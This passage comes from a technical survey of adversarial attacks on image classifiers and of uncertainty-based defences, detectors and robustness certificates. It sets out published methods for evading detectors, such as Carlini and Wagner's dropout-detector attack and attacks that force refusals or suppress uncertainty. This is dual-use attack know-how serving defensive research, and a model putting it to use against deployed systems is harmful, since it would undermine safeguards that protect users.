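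In an example code with 16-bit codewords, any two codewords differ in eight bits. Each class's score is the number of matching bits minus the number of mismatches, so a clean image scores 16 for its own class and 0 for any other. If an attacker flips four of the eight bits that separate the correct class from a wrong one, both classes score 8. A fifth flip puts the wrong class ahead by 10 to 6, but the close scores still indicate uncertainty. Flipping all eight gives the wrong class 16 and the correct class 0, so the scores no longer indicate any uncertainty.

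These codes work well against random errors because eight particular bits rarely flip together by chance. But an attacker chooses which bits to flip, and one perturbation can flip many of them if the predictors rely on similar features. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented Verma and Swami's scheme in 2020, along with twelve other defences.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attached a linear classifier to each of several layers of one network and combined the votes. They had observed that an attack which makes the final layer mistake a dog for a car often leaves the middle layers still predicting "dog". The network also receives each image at four resolutions at once, with added noise and small random shifts. They reported that, without adversarial training, it reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100,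 a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both figures were under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 and close to the best results for any method.

A plain average of the votes would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the rest, so the defence uses a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers, and finally takes the median for each class, or a fixed rank such as the third highest. Consider three layers and two classes, with the third layer fooled:

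| | Dog | Car | Dog, after subtraction | Car, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | 1.7 | 3.3 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −2 |

The average gives "car" and CrossMax gives "dog". But the median also hides most of the network from the attacker's gradient. In this example, the output depends only on the −2 from layer 1, so the gradient doesn't show how to fool layer 2. As the image changes, a different layer may supply the median, which can abruptly change the direction of the attack.

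Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, confirmed that the original evaluation suffered from gradient masking. One of their checks was to retrain the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one in only 60% of cases. They then trained the defence with its published code and built up a stronger attack step by step, testing it on 100 images from each dataset:

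| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a version that averages the votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues' largest single improvement over AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 came from a transfer attack computed on a copy of the model without CrossMax. On CIFAR-100, the same step lowered accuracy by another 12 points. Bradshaw's Gaussian-process hybrid had also lost more accuracy to transferred adversarial examples than to those computed on it directly. After Zhang and colleagues' attacks, the CrossMax model kept 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had kept under the same perturbation limit in 2017.

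An earlier version of the report by Zhang's team put the defence's robust accuracy near zero, but the attack contained a bug. It ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the perturbation budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes could accumulate. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, re-ran the code and found a change of 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. Zhang's team acknowledged the bug, and the results in the table come from the corrected attack.

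Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, with classifiers on all 54 layers, and measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls this figure preliminary, and it doesn't conflict with the critics' 14%, which is for a different model. He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, with a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience chose the same wrong labels as the model. Two images are very little evidence, but they give some reason to doubt that a budget of 8/255 always preserves the true label on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable traces of the new class in some, but not all, of the adversarial examples they inspected.

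## Whether uncertainty exposes an attacked input

A model that misclassifies an attacked image can still be safe to use if it abstains when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The claim that attacked inputs will raise uncertainty above that threshold is weaker than a claim of robustness, because it allows the model to be wrong. Feng and colleagues' PGD+ attack produced mistakes with low uncertainty in several Bayesian networks, so the claim fails for at least some methods. Other uncertainty-based detectors detected most of the attacks in early tests, but such results depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about the detector.

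### The dropout detector

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the off-data hypothesis. An attacked image leaves the data of its true class, but it can end up far from the data of the wrong class or very close to them. To catch the distant images, they used a density estimate, which adds up the RBF similarities between the image's features in the last hidden layer and those of training images in the predicted class. To catch the close ones, they used dropout. The network classifies the image $T = 50$ times with random parts switched off, which gives probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_T$, and the uncertainty is

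$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|p_t\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\right\|^2.$$

$U$ is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities across passes. If two passes give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), then $U = 0.02$. If every pass gives (0.1, 0.9), then $U = 0$, whether or not the answer is right.

On several standard tasks, a simple classifier that combined the two measures had an 85% to 93% chance of rating a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean or merely noisy one. The attacks in these tests were designed only to change the predicted label.

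Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested this detector and nine others against attackers who were unaware of the defence, knew its type, or knew all its parameters. With a threshold of 0.02, the dropout test caught 96% of attacks on MNIST made with FGSM or with JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. When they ran their own stronger attack without accounting for the detector, the test caught 75% of the attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

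Their first attempt to evade the detector largely failed. They treated "attacked" as an extra class whose score exceeded all the others whenever $U$ was above the threshold, then ran their usual attack on the combined model. The detector still caught 60% of the images, so if they had stopped there, the defence would have seemed partly successful. The attack struggled because $U$ depends on probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant $c$ could balance the terms of the attack's objective.

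The second attempt left $U$ out altogether. Carlini and Wagner drew $K$ networks with different random parts switched off and minimised the sum of the ordinary losses for a wrong class $t$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i^{(j)}(x') - Z_t^{(j)}(x'),\, -\kappa\right).$$

Here $Z_i^{(j)}$ is the logit for class $i$ in network $j$. When all the sampled networks favour the same wrong class, newly sampled networks usually do too, and the variance is small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

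Evading the detector required larger perturbations. The average $L_2$ distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where the changes were becoming visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still couldn't see the difference. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. They attribute the extra distance to the randomness, which forces the attacker to fool networks whose exact settings are unknown, as in a transfer attack. Their attack accepts a perturbation of any size, so the 98% success rate doesn't measure how often it would succeed within a fixed size limit. Under a tight limit, the dropout test would probably stop some attacks.

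The density estimate did worse on photographs than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases, even though the attack did not take density into account. This also matters for Gaussian-process heads, which measure familiarity in the same way. On MNIST, the estimate detected attacks that were not designed to evade it, and evading it raised the average distance from the original image to 3.81.

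LiBRe (2021) applies the Bayesian version of this idea to large networks. It makes only the last few layers of a trained network Bayesian and fine-tunes them, and it needs no adversarial examples for training. The layers below stay deterministic, so the argument about matching features still applies, although the attacker must match them at an earlier layer than with a Bayesian head. Sabour and colleagues needed larger perturbations to match features at earlier layers.

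### Forcing the model to refuse

An attacker can also leave the label alone and aim at the uncertainty. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, write both versions of this attack as one problem:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \gamma\, U(x+\delta).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives an overconfidence attack, which lowers the uncertainty so that a wrong or meaningless answer passes the threshold. Setting $\gamma = -1$ gives an underconfidence attack, which raises the uncertainty so that the system rejects inputs it could have handled. A doctor who relies on a model to pick out the difficult scans would then have to check all of them.

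Suppose a network for traffic signs has three classes and refuses any image with a predictive entropy above 1 bit. An attacker could do either of the following to a photograph of a stop sign:

| | Logits (stop, yield, speed limit) | Probabilities | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.40 bits | Correct answer |
| Underconfidence attack | 2.3, 1.9, 0.9 | 0.52, 0.35, 0.13 | 1.40 bits | Refusal |
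| Confident mistake | 1, 5, 0 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.19 bits | Wrong answer accepted |

Under the underconfidence attack, "stop" remains the most likely class, so the image still counts towards robust accuracy even though the system gives no answer. This attack is also easier than causing a confident mistake. The attacker only has to shrink the lead of "stop" over "yield" from 3 to 0.4, a change of 2.6, whereas causing the confident mistake means moving the lead from 3 to −4, a change of 7.

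The same holds for any rule that refuses uncertain inputs. Such a rule refuses inputs on both sides of the decision boundary, so an attacker pushing an input toward the boundary can trigger a refusal before crossing it. A perturbation budget too small to change any label may be enough to make the system refuse most inputs. Lowering the uncertainty threshold for refusal protects better against wrong answers but makes refusals easier to force.

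Galil and El-Yaniv identified attacks of this kind in 2021. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes how the 2021 method moves correctly classified inputs closer to the decision boundary and misclassified ones further away, without causing new mistakes. The model's accuracy stays the same, but its confidence becomes a poor guide to which answers are right. The attacker has to know the correct labels to do this.

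Obadinma and colleagues measured the damage when the attacker sees only the model's outputs. They adapted Square Attack so that it accepts a change only if the label stays the same and the confidence moves in the desired direction. Underconfidence attacks on a ResNet-50 had these effects:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Mean confidence, clean | Mean confidence, attacked | ECE, clean | ECE, attacked | Average queries |
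|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.2% | 54.0% | 74 |
| Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) | 96.6% | 93.6% | 60.5% | 3.5% | 36.1% | 334 |
| German traffic signs | 97.2% | 98.0% | 59.1% | 1.9% | 39.6% | 198 |

On traffic signs, a rule that rejected any prediction below 90% confidence would have accepted most clean images and rejected many attacked ones, even though the network still classified 97% of the attacked images correctly.

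Overconfidence attacks did less harm to calibration. On CIFAR-100 they raised the mean confidence to 99.6%, but the calibration error rose only to 12.4%, because most of the answers were right anyway. The worst case combines both directions. If a model with $K$ classes has accuracy $q$, an attacker who knows the labels can try to push the confidence in every correct answer down to $1/K$ and the confidence in every wrong one up to 1. The calibration error is then

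$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K},$$

or 99.1% for the CIFAR-100 model. The combined attack reached 60.6% within its limit on queries.

Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with confidence near 90%, lowering it by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it towards 100% took 36.5. Near 80%, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8. Part of the difference comes from the softmax. With two classes, lowering confidence from 90% to 80% requires changing the gap between the logits by 0.81, while raising it from 90% to 99% requires a change of 2.40.

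Existing detectors of adversarial examples were less effective against these attacks. One that examines an image's frequency spectrum scored 100% on ordinary Square Attack images from CIFAR-100 but 70.5% on the underconfidence version, where 50% is chance. The score of another, which measures how far the features lie from each class, fell from 99.8% to 90.2%. Averaging two architectures didn't solve the problem either. Attacks computed on a vision transformer alone lowered the average confidence of a transformer and a ResNet together from 92% to 71%.

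Obadinma and colleagues also propose a fix that maps low confidence scores to higher ones, which was the best overall at limiting calibration error. It works because most answers are correct. But if the mapping keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, it can't improve a refusal rule, for the same reason that temperature scaling can't with two classes.

### Suppressing the uncertainty

Grosse and colleagues had already shown that Gaussian-process classifiers can make confident mistakes with low uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues instead studied attackers who want low uncertainty whether or not the answer is right. They compared three attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. One directly minimises the variance of the predictions. Another pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class, so uncertainty first rises near the decision boundary and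 falls only after the label has changed. The third, the stabilising attack, pushes towards the class the model already predicts, so it has no boundary to cross. It was generally the most effective.

Ensembles of five separately trained networks were the easiest to deceive. At 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance of the ensemble's predictions to around $10^{-6}$, compared with around $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout, although both had started at similar levels. This is probably because the attacker can optimise against all five fixed networks in an ensemble, while dropout draws new networks for every prediction.

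Attacks that suppress uncertainty do the most damage when the inputs are unfamiliar. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the network had never seen, and attacked only the unfamiliar images. The network mostly rejected the unfamiliar images first when they weren't attacked, but a large enough perturbation made it reject familiar images before them.

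Ledda and colleagues also attacked DUQ, the radial-basis method that measures distance to a class centroid. Its uncertainty estimates worsened quickly under small perturbations, but larger ones did not reduce its accuracy on the mixed set to zero. They suggest that unfamiliar images may be hard to bring close to a centroid. The attack may also have been too weak. It took only ten steps of 0.001, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, even when the budget was larger. DUQ's saturating gradients may have weakened it further.

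#### Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet network estimates epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. It outputs a positive number for each class, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, and together these define a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities rather than a single set. The average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / \alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the numbers and acts as a count of evidence. With two classes, outputs of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give each class an average probability of 0.5. The first means that the training data contained almost nothing like this input, and the second that it contained many similar inputs with both labels.

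Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four such models with PGD, aiming only at the label, and checked whether the spread of the Dirichlet distribution could separate attacked images from clean ones. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for different $L_2$ budgets:

| Model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
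|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet (estimates the density of the features) | 63.4 | 66.9 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| PriorNet (also trains on unfamiliar data) | 53.3 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
| DDNet (learns from an ensemble) | 55.8 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| EvNet (trains on squared error) | 48.4 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 42.5 |

With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a random ordering scores 50. The worst possible detector flags every clean image before any attacked one. By the time it has found a fraction $t$ of the attacked images, only $t/(1+t)$ of the images it has flagged are attacked, so its score is

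$$\int_0^1 \frac{t}{1+t}\,dt = 1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.307.$$

PostNet and DDNet nearly reach this minimum at a budget of 4, assigning higher certainty to almost every attacked image than to the clean ones. The same pattern appears in attacked CLIP models. A defender could try refusing images with suspiciously high certainty instead. But the scores pass through 50 at intermediate budgets, where neither high nor low certainty identifies attacked images, and an attacker who knew the rule could choose such a budget.

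The results were better on a table of electric motor measurements, where PostNet scored 36.9 at a perturbation budget of 0.5 and 99.0 at a budget of 4. Kopetzki and colleagues note that density estimates work better on tabular data. Such an estimate can evidently catch a large perturbation there, but not a moderate one.

They then attacked the uncertainty directly, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. Without an attack, PostNet scored 81.8 at telling the two apart. With an attack budget of 0.5, its score fell to 22.4 when the attacker made familiar images look unfamiliar and to 23.3 when the attacker did the reverse, both worse than a random ordering. Adversarial training on label attacks made the predicted classes more robust but didn't help any model detect those attacks.

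#### Bayesian predictions

Arce and colleagues also tested how their attacks affect selective prediction. They mixed equal numbers of handwritten digits and unfamiliar letters and had the Bayesian network classify only the images for which its predictions had the lowest entropy. Without an attack, it kept mostly digits and was highly accurate. When the attacks raised the entropy for digits and lowered it for letters, accuracy fell sharply whatever share of the images the network classified.

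One of their examples did resist. In Bayesian linear regression, the variance of a prediction is

$$x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x + \sigma^2,$$

where $\Lambda^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance of the weights and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data. An attacker who changes $x$ can't affect the noise and can increase the other term only by moving away from the training data. With many training points that term is tiny, so Arce and colleagues used a dataset of only ten to make the attack visible. Even then, it failed to raise the variance to the target they had set. Here the attacker has to move the input itself far from the data, whereas in a neural network it is enough to move the features.

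Attackers also don't always need the exact model. In the wine example, Arce and colleagues tried to double both the mean and the spread of the predicted quality. Attacks computed on a network with a different architecture, or on one trained on a third of the data, did nearly as well as attacks computed with full knowledge of the model. Only an attacker restricted to the seven least informative of the 11 measurements did much worse.

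### From a detector to a classifier

The failures of particular detectors don't rule out a better one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt, because it proves that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier.

A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a clean input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. The new classifier handles an input $\hat{x}$, which may have been attacked, as follows:

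1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output its label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the attacker moved a clean input $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search can't come back empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

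$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, so if it accepts $x'$, it gives $x'$ the correct label. The classifier therefore correctly classifies every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$.

For example, put a clean cat picture at 0 on a line and let $\epsilon = 2$. The detector accepts inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 as cats, rejects everything else up to a distance of 2, and calls anything beyond that a dog. An attacker with a budget of 1 moves the picture to 1. The classifier searches within 1 of the moved picture, from 0 to 2, where the detector accepts only cats. If the attacker could move the picture to 1.2, the search would run from 0.2 to 2.2 and might return a dog. Similarly, an error-correcting code that detects a given number of errors can correct about half as many.

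The classifier is too slow to use, because step 2 searches a ball in thousands of dimensions for an accepted input. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. That detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within $\epsilon/2$. So the option to reject can at best double the perturbation budget that a model withstands, if we ignore computing time. But the new detector is only as accurate on clean inputs as the classifier was under attack.

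### What strong detection claims imply

The theorem makes it possible to compare a detector's results with those of ordinary robust classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated the accuracy with detection from the bound

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false alarms} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary errors}).$$

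In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. In 2019, Miller and colleagues claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% for a CIFAR-10 detector at an $L_2$ budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that budget. The results of Feinman and colleagues implied at least 43% at a budget of 2.7, compared with 36% for the best classifier at half of it. A 2021 paper claimed at least 74% for an MNIST detector at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace the image with one from another class.

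Such a claim means either that there has been an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification or that the attacks were too weak. Tramèr considers the second more likely but doesn't prove it, since a slow classifier might be far more robust than the fast ones we know. He thinks this unlikely because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, and the errors appear on new ones. Most of the 14 detectors had also been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

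The theorem doesn't rule out useful detectors, since a detector that withstood perturbations twice as large as a classifier can would still be useful. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one provably robust classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a provably robust detector had 37% at up to 8/255.

Under Tramèr's definition, a detector succeeds whenever it rejects a perturbed input, so it could be perfectly robust in his sense even if an attacker could make it reject every input.

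### Testing a batch of inputs

A detector that judges a group of inputs together can use evidence too weak to show that any single input was attacked. Suppose an attack raises some uncertainty score by 0.3 standard deviations on average. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test on a single input catches about 9% of attacks. Averaging the score over 50 attacked inputs raises the detection rate to about 68%, and averaging over 100 raises it to about 91%.

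Early batch tests were poor at detecting attacks. Carlini and Wagner tried one based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the average positions of two sets of images in a kernel space. It did not detect a set of 100 attacked images on MNIST or 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Later versions did better by comparing the classifier's features instead of the pixels, but they still needed large batches.

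The strongest recent result comes from Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, who argue that attacks change the spread of the features more than their average. Their test compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using two measures:

- **Spread across the batch.** With a Gaussian kernel, this is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and the batch has 0.4, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6, and the test records the squared difference, 0.04.
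- **Sensitivity to noise.** The test adds random noise to each image several times and records how the features vary. Attacked images often lie near a decision boundary, so their features should be less stable.

The test combines both measures into one number and sets the threshold by shuffling. It mixes the batch with the reference images, splits them at random many times and recomputes the number for each split. If the batch is clean, the real split is like any random one, so its number exceeds 95% of the shuffled values at most 5% of the time. This guarantee applies to each batch separately, so a system that tested 1,000 clean batches a day could raise about 50 false alarms.

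On CIFAR-10, with PGD at a budget of 4/255, the test flagged essentially every batch of ten attacked images. The best earlier method in the comparison flagged 75%, and an MMD test on the classifier's features flagged 29%. Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that fooled the classifier while minimising the very number that the test computes:

| Attack target | 10 images, ordinary PGD | 10 images, adaptive | 20 images, adaptive | 50 images, adaptive |
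|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Noise sensitivity only | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| Both (USAD) | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The combined test held up much better than the dropout detector against an attacker who knew about it, but the advantage is suspiciously large. For ten images, the two separate detection rates add up to only 57.4%, well below the 81.8% for the combination. It may be that hard to suppress both signals at once while keeping the wrong label. However, a poorly balanced objective would produce the same pattern, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the dropout detector. An attack that optimised the two measures in turn, or took the whole batch into account, would help decide between these explanations.

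Attackers can also make detection harder by mixing attacked images with clean ones. In batches of 50 under ordinary PGD, Zhou and colleagues found that the test flagged 90% of batches with 20 attacked images, but only 35% of those with ten. The measure of spread alone still flagged 78% of the batches with ten, but the adaptive attack suppressed that measure most easily. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can hide a single attacked image among ordinary traffic, and no batch test of this kind is likely to detect it.

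This weakness also explains why the result doesn't conflict with Tramèr's theorem, which he states for single inputs. His proof would extend to a batch treated as one long input only if the test rejected every batch containing even one successful attack. USAD detects a campaign but can't identify which images belong to it. After an alarm, the operator has to refuse the whole batch or inspect it by other means, so an attacker could also use a few altered images to block other people's images.

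An alarm doesn't prove there was an attack, because the test detects any change in the features it measures. Zhou and colleagues note that harmless changes in the data can also trigger it.

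## Guarantees that use probability

Attacks give only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. A certificate proves that, for a given input, no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer. The share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. Every certificate needs some limit on how much the output can change when the input moves a given distance. Methods differ in what probability adds to that limit, and in some it adds nothing.

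### Gaussian-process classifiers

The formula for a Gaussian process's mean, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, shows directly how fast its output can change. With an RBF kernel of lengthscale $\ell$, each similarity changes by at most $0.61/\ell$ per unit of distance, so

$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le \frac{0.61}{\ell}\,\|\delta\|_2 \sum_i |\alpha_i|.$$

In the earlier example, with a cat at 0, a dog at 4 and a lengthscale of 1, both weights are about 1 in magnitude. The mean starts at 1 and can't fall by more than 1.21 per unit, so the cat keeps its label under any perturbation shorter than 0.82. The actual decision boundary is at 2. The bound is loose because it assumes that both similarities change at their steepest rate at the same place.

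Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, tighten the bound by cutting the input space into slices and bounding the change in each. They count altered pixels instead of measuring distance. For every pixel, they bound how far the mean can rise when only that pixel changes, whatever the values of the other pixels. They then add up the largest of these bounds to find the minimum number of pixels an attacker must alter to turn a confident answer into a confident mistake. An answer counts as confident if its score is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of scores on the training data, so the guarantee doesn't cover images that start near the boundary.

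When the classifier distinguished 0s from 1s at full MNIST resolution, the minimum ranged from 15 to 76 pixels, depending on the lengthscale. On a spam dataset the classifier was over 85% accurate, but the method couldn't rule out a confident mistake from a single changed input. In another test on 0s and 1s, the method certified that an attack must change at least three pixels, and an actual attack changed five, so the true minimum is between three and five. The bound loosens with more training points, so Smith and colleagues summarised the data with a few representative points, which reduced accuracy. On small images of 3s and 5s, using two such points gave a guarantee of three pixels at 78% accuracy, while using five gave a guarantee of only two pixels at over 90%.

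The guarantee depends only on how slowly the mean changes. Smith and colleagues deliberately left the variance out of the calculation, so none of this protection comes from uncertainty.

The variance does matter in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, where Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) consider functions drawn at random from the posterior. They bound the probability that such a function falls by more than $d$ somewhere in the neighbourhood of a test point. Checking the points one by one isn't enough. If ten points are each safe with probability 0.85, independently of one another, all ten are safe with a probability of only $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.20. Their bound for the whole neighbourhood is

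$$P(\text{fall} > d) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\eta^2}{2\xi}\right),$$

where $\xi$ is the largest variance of the difference between the function's value at the test point and its value nearby. To get $\eta$, which must be positive, they subtract two amounts from $d$: the largest fall in the mean, and an allowance for random fluctuation that depends on how fast the function can vary and on the number of dimensions. If $d = 1$, the mean falls by 0.3 and the allowance is 0.2, then $\eta = 0.5$. With $\xi = 0.04$, the probability is at most 4%. With $\xi = 0.08$ it is at most 21%, even if the allowance stays the same. More uncertainty gives a weaker guarantee, which is the reverse of what advocates of uncertainty as a defence might expect.

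Cardelli and colleagues also used their method to examine defences that reject inputs with high variance. For three MNIST digits, they calculated the ratio of the highest possible variance near each image to the variance at the image. This ratio grew with the number of training examples, which should make perturbed inputs easier to detect. But it fell quickly as they added layers to the network that their kernel imitates. They suggest this could explain the mixed results of variance thresholds on deep networks.

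In practice, a classifier usually averages over the posterior. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, bound the lowest and highest class probability that this average can reach within the perturbation budget. They first bound the mean and variance over the whole permitted region. Suppose that the mean stays between 0.5 and 1.5 and the variance between 0.1 and 0.4. With the probit function, a common way of turning scores into probabilities, the probability of the class then stays between

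$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.4}}\right) = 0.66 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1.1}}\right) = 0.92,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the range is too wide to settle the question, the method splits the region in two and repeats the calculation on each half. With two classes, the label is safe as soon as the mean can't reach zero, and the variance affects only the model's confidence.

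The method finds the true range to any chosen precision, but in the worst case the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of pixels the attacker may change. For single MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, Patanè and colleagues let only ten selected pixels vary. Even so, the method proved that adversarial examples existed near an MNIST digit for which a gradient attack had found none. They also report that, on MNIST, a more accurate approximation of the posterior made the class probabilities about five times more stable than the Laplace approximation did. This gives some support for careful inference, though the result concerns how stable the probabilities are rather than whether an attack can change the label.

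A simpler bound uses only two training points, the one under attack and its most similar neighbour from the other class. *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* (Maeshima and Otsuka, 2024) applies it to a classifier that draws one random value from the process's prediction and classifies by its sign. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation that these two points alone would give at the attacked input, the attack's success probability is below $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$. In the cat-and-dog example, this bound is 3% when the input moves by 0.5, 23% when it moves by 1 and 38% when it moves by 1.5. A classifier that used the mean would make no mistakes at any of these points, so the errors here come from the uncertainty. The kernel and the distance to the other class provide the protection.

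The theorem assumes that the other training points barely affect the mean. On pairs of ImageNet classes, the simplified bound held for 99% or more of the attacked images. But the attack only moved each training image a fixed distance of 10 towards its nearest neighbour in the other class, which was 90 away on average. With the widest kernel reported, two images 90 apart have a similarity of about $10^{-70}$. A process with that kernel does little more than memorize its training examples. Grosse and colleagues showed that security in this case is easy to achieve but useless.

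*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) applies similar mathematics to very wide networks with random weights, which behave like Gaussian processes. With high probability, an attacker has to change an input of $n$ values by at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1.8%. The proof requires enough variance at each input and a limit on how fast the kernel's features change. The guarantee extends to Bayesian training only if the true labels come from a random network of the same kind, and there is no reason to assume that for photographs.

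### From features back to pixels

These bounds hold in the space where the kernel measures distance. In a hybrid like Bradshaw's, the kernel measures distance between features, but the attacker changes pixels. A guarantee based on how many of the kernel's inputs are altered is then useless, since changing one pixel can alter all 25 features.

A distance guarantee in feature space carries over to pixel space only if the extractor has a known stretch limit $L_2$, and the radius must then be divided by $L_2$. With the $L_2$ of 57.7 from the earlier table, the cat's certified distance of 0.82 in feature space becomes 0.014 in pixel space. That is less than a hundredth of the 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

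The stretch limit must also be correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier programs for certifying networks through stretch limits were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. One cause is power iteration, a common method for estimating how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes a network look smoother than it is. If the true limit is 3 and the program calculates 2.5, it overstates the certified radius by 20%. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

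### Bayesian neural networks

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two quantities that one might certify. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior has no adversarial example within the budget:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \text{Prob}_{w}\left(\text{network } w \text{ is correct for every permitted input}\right).$$

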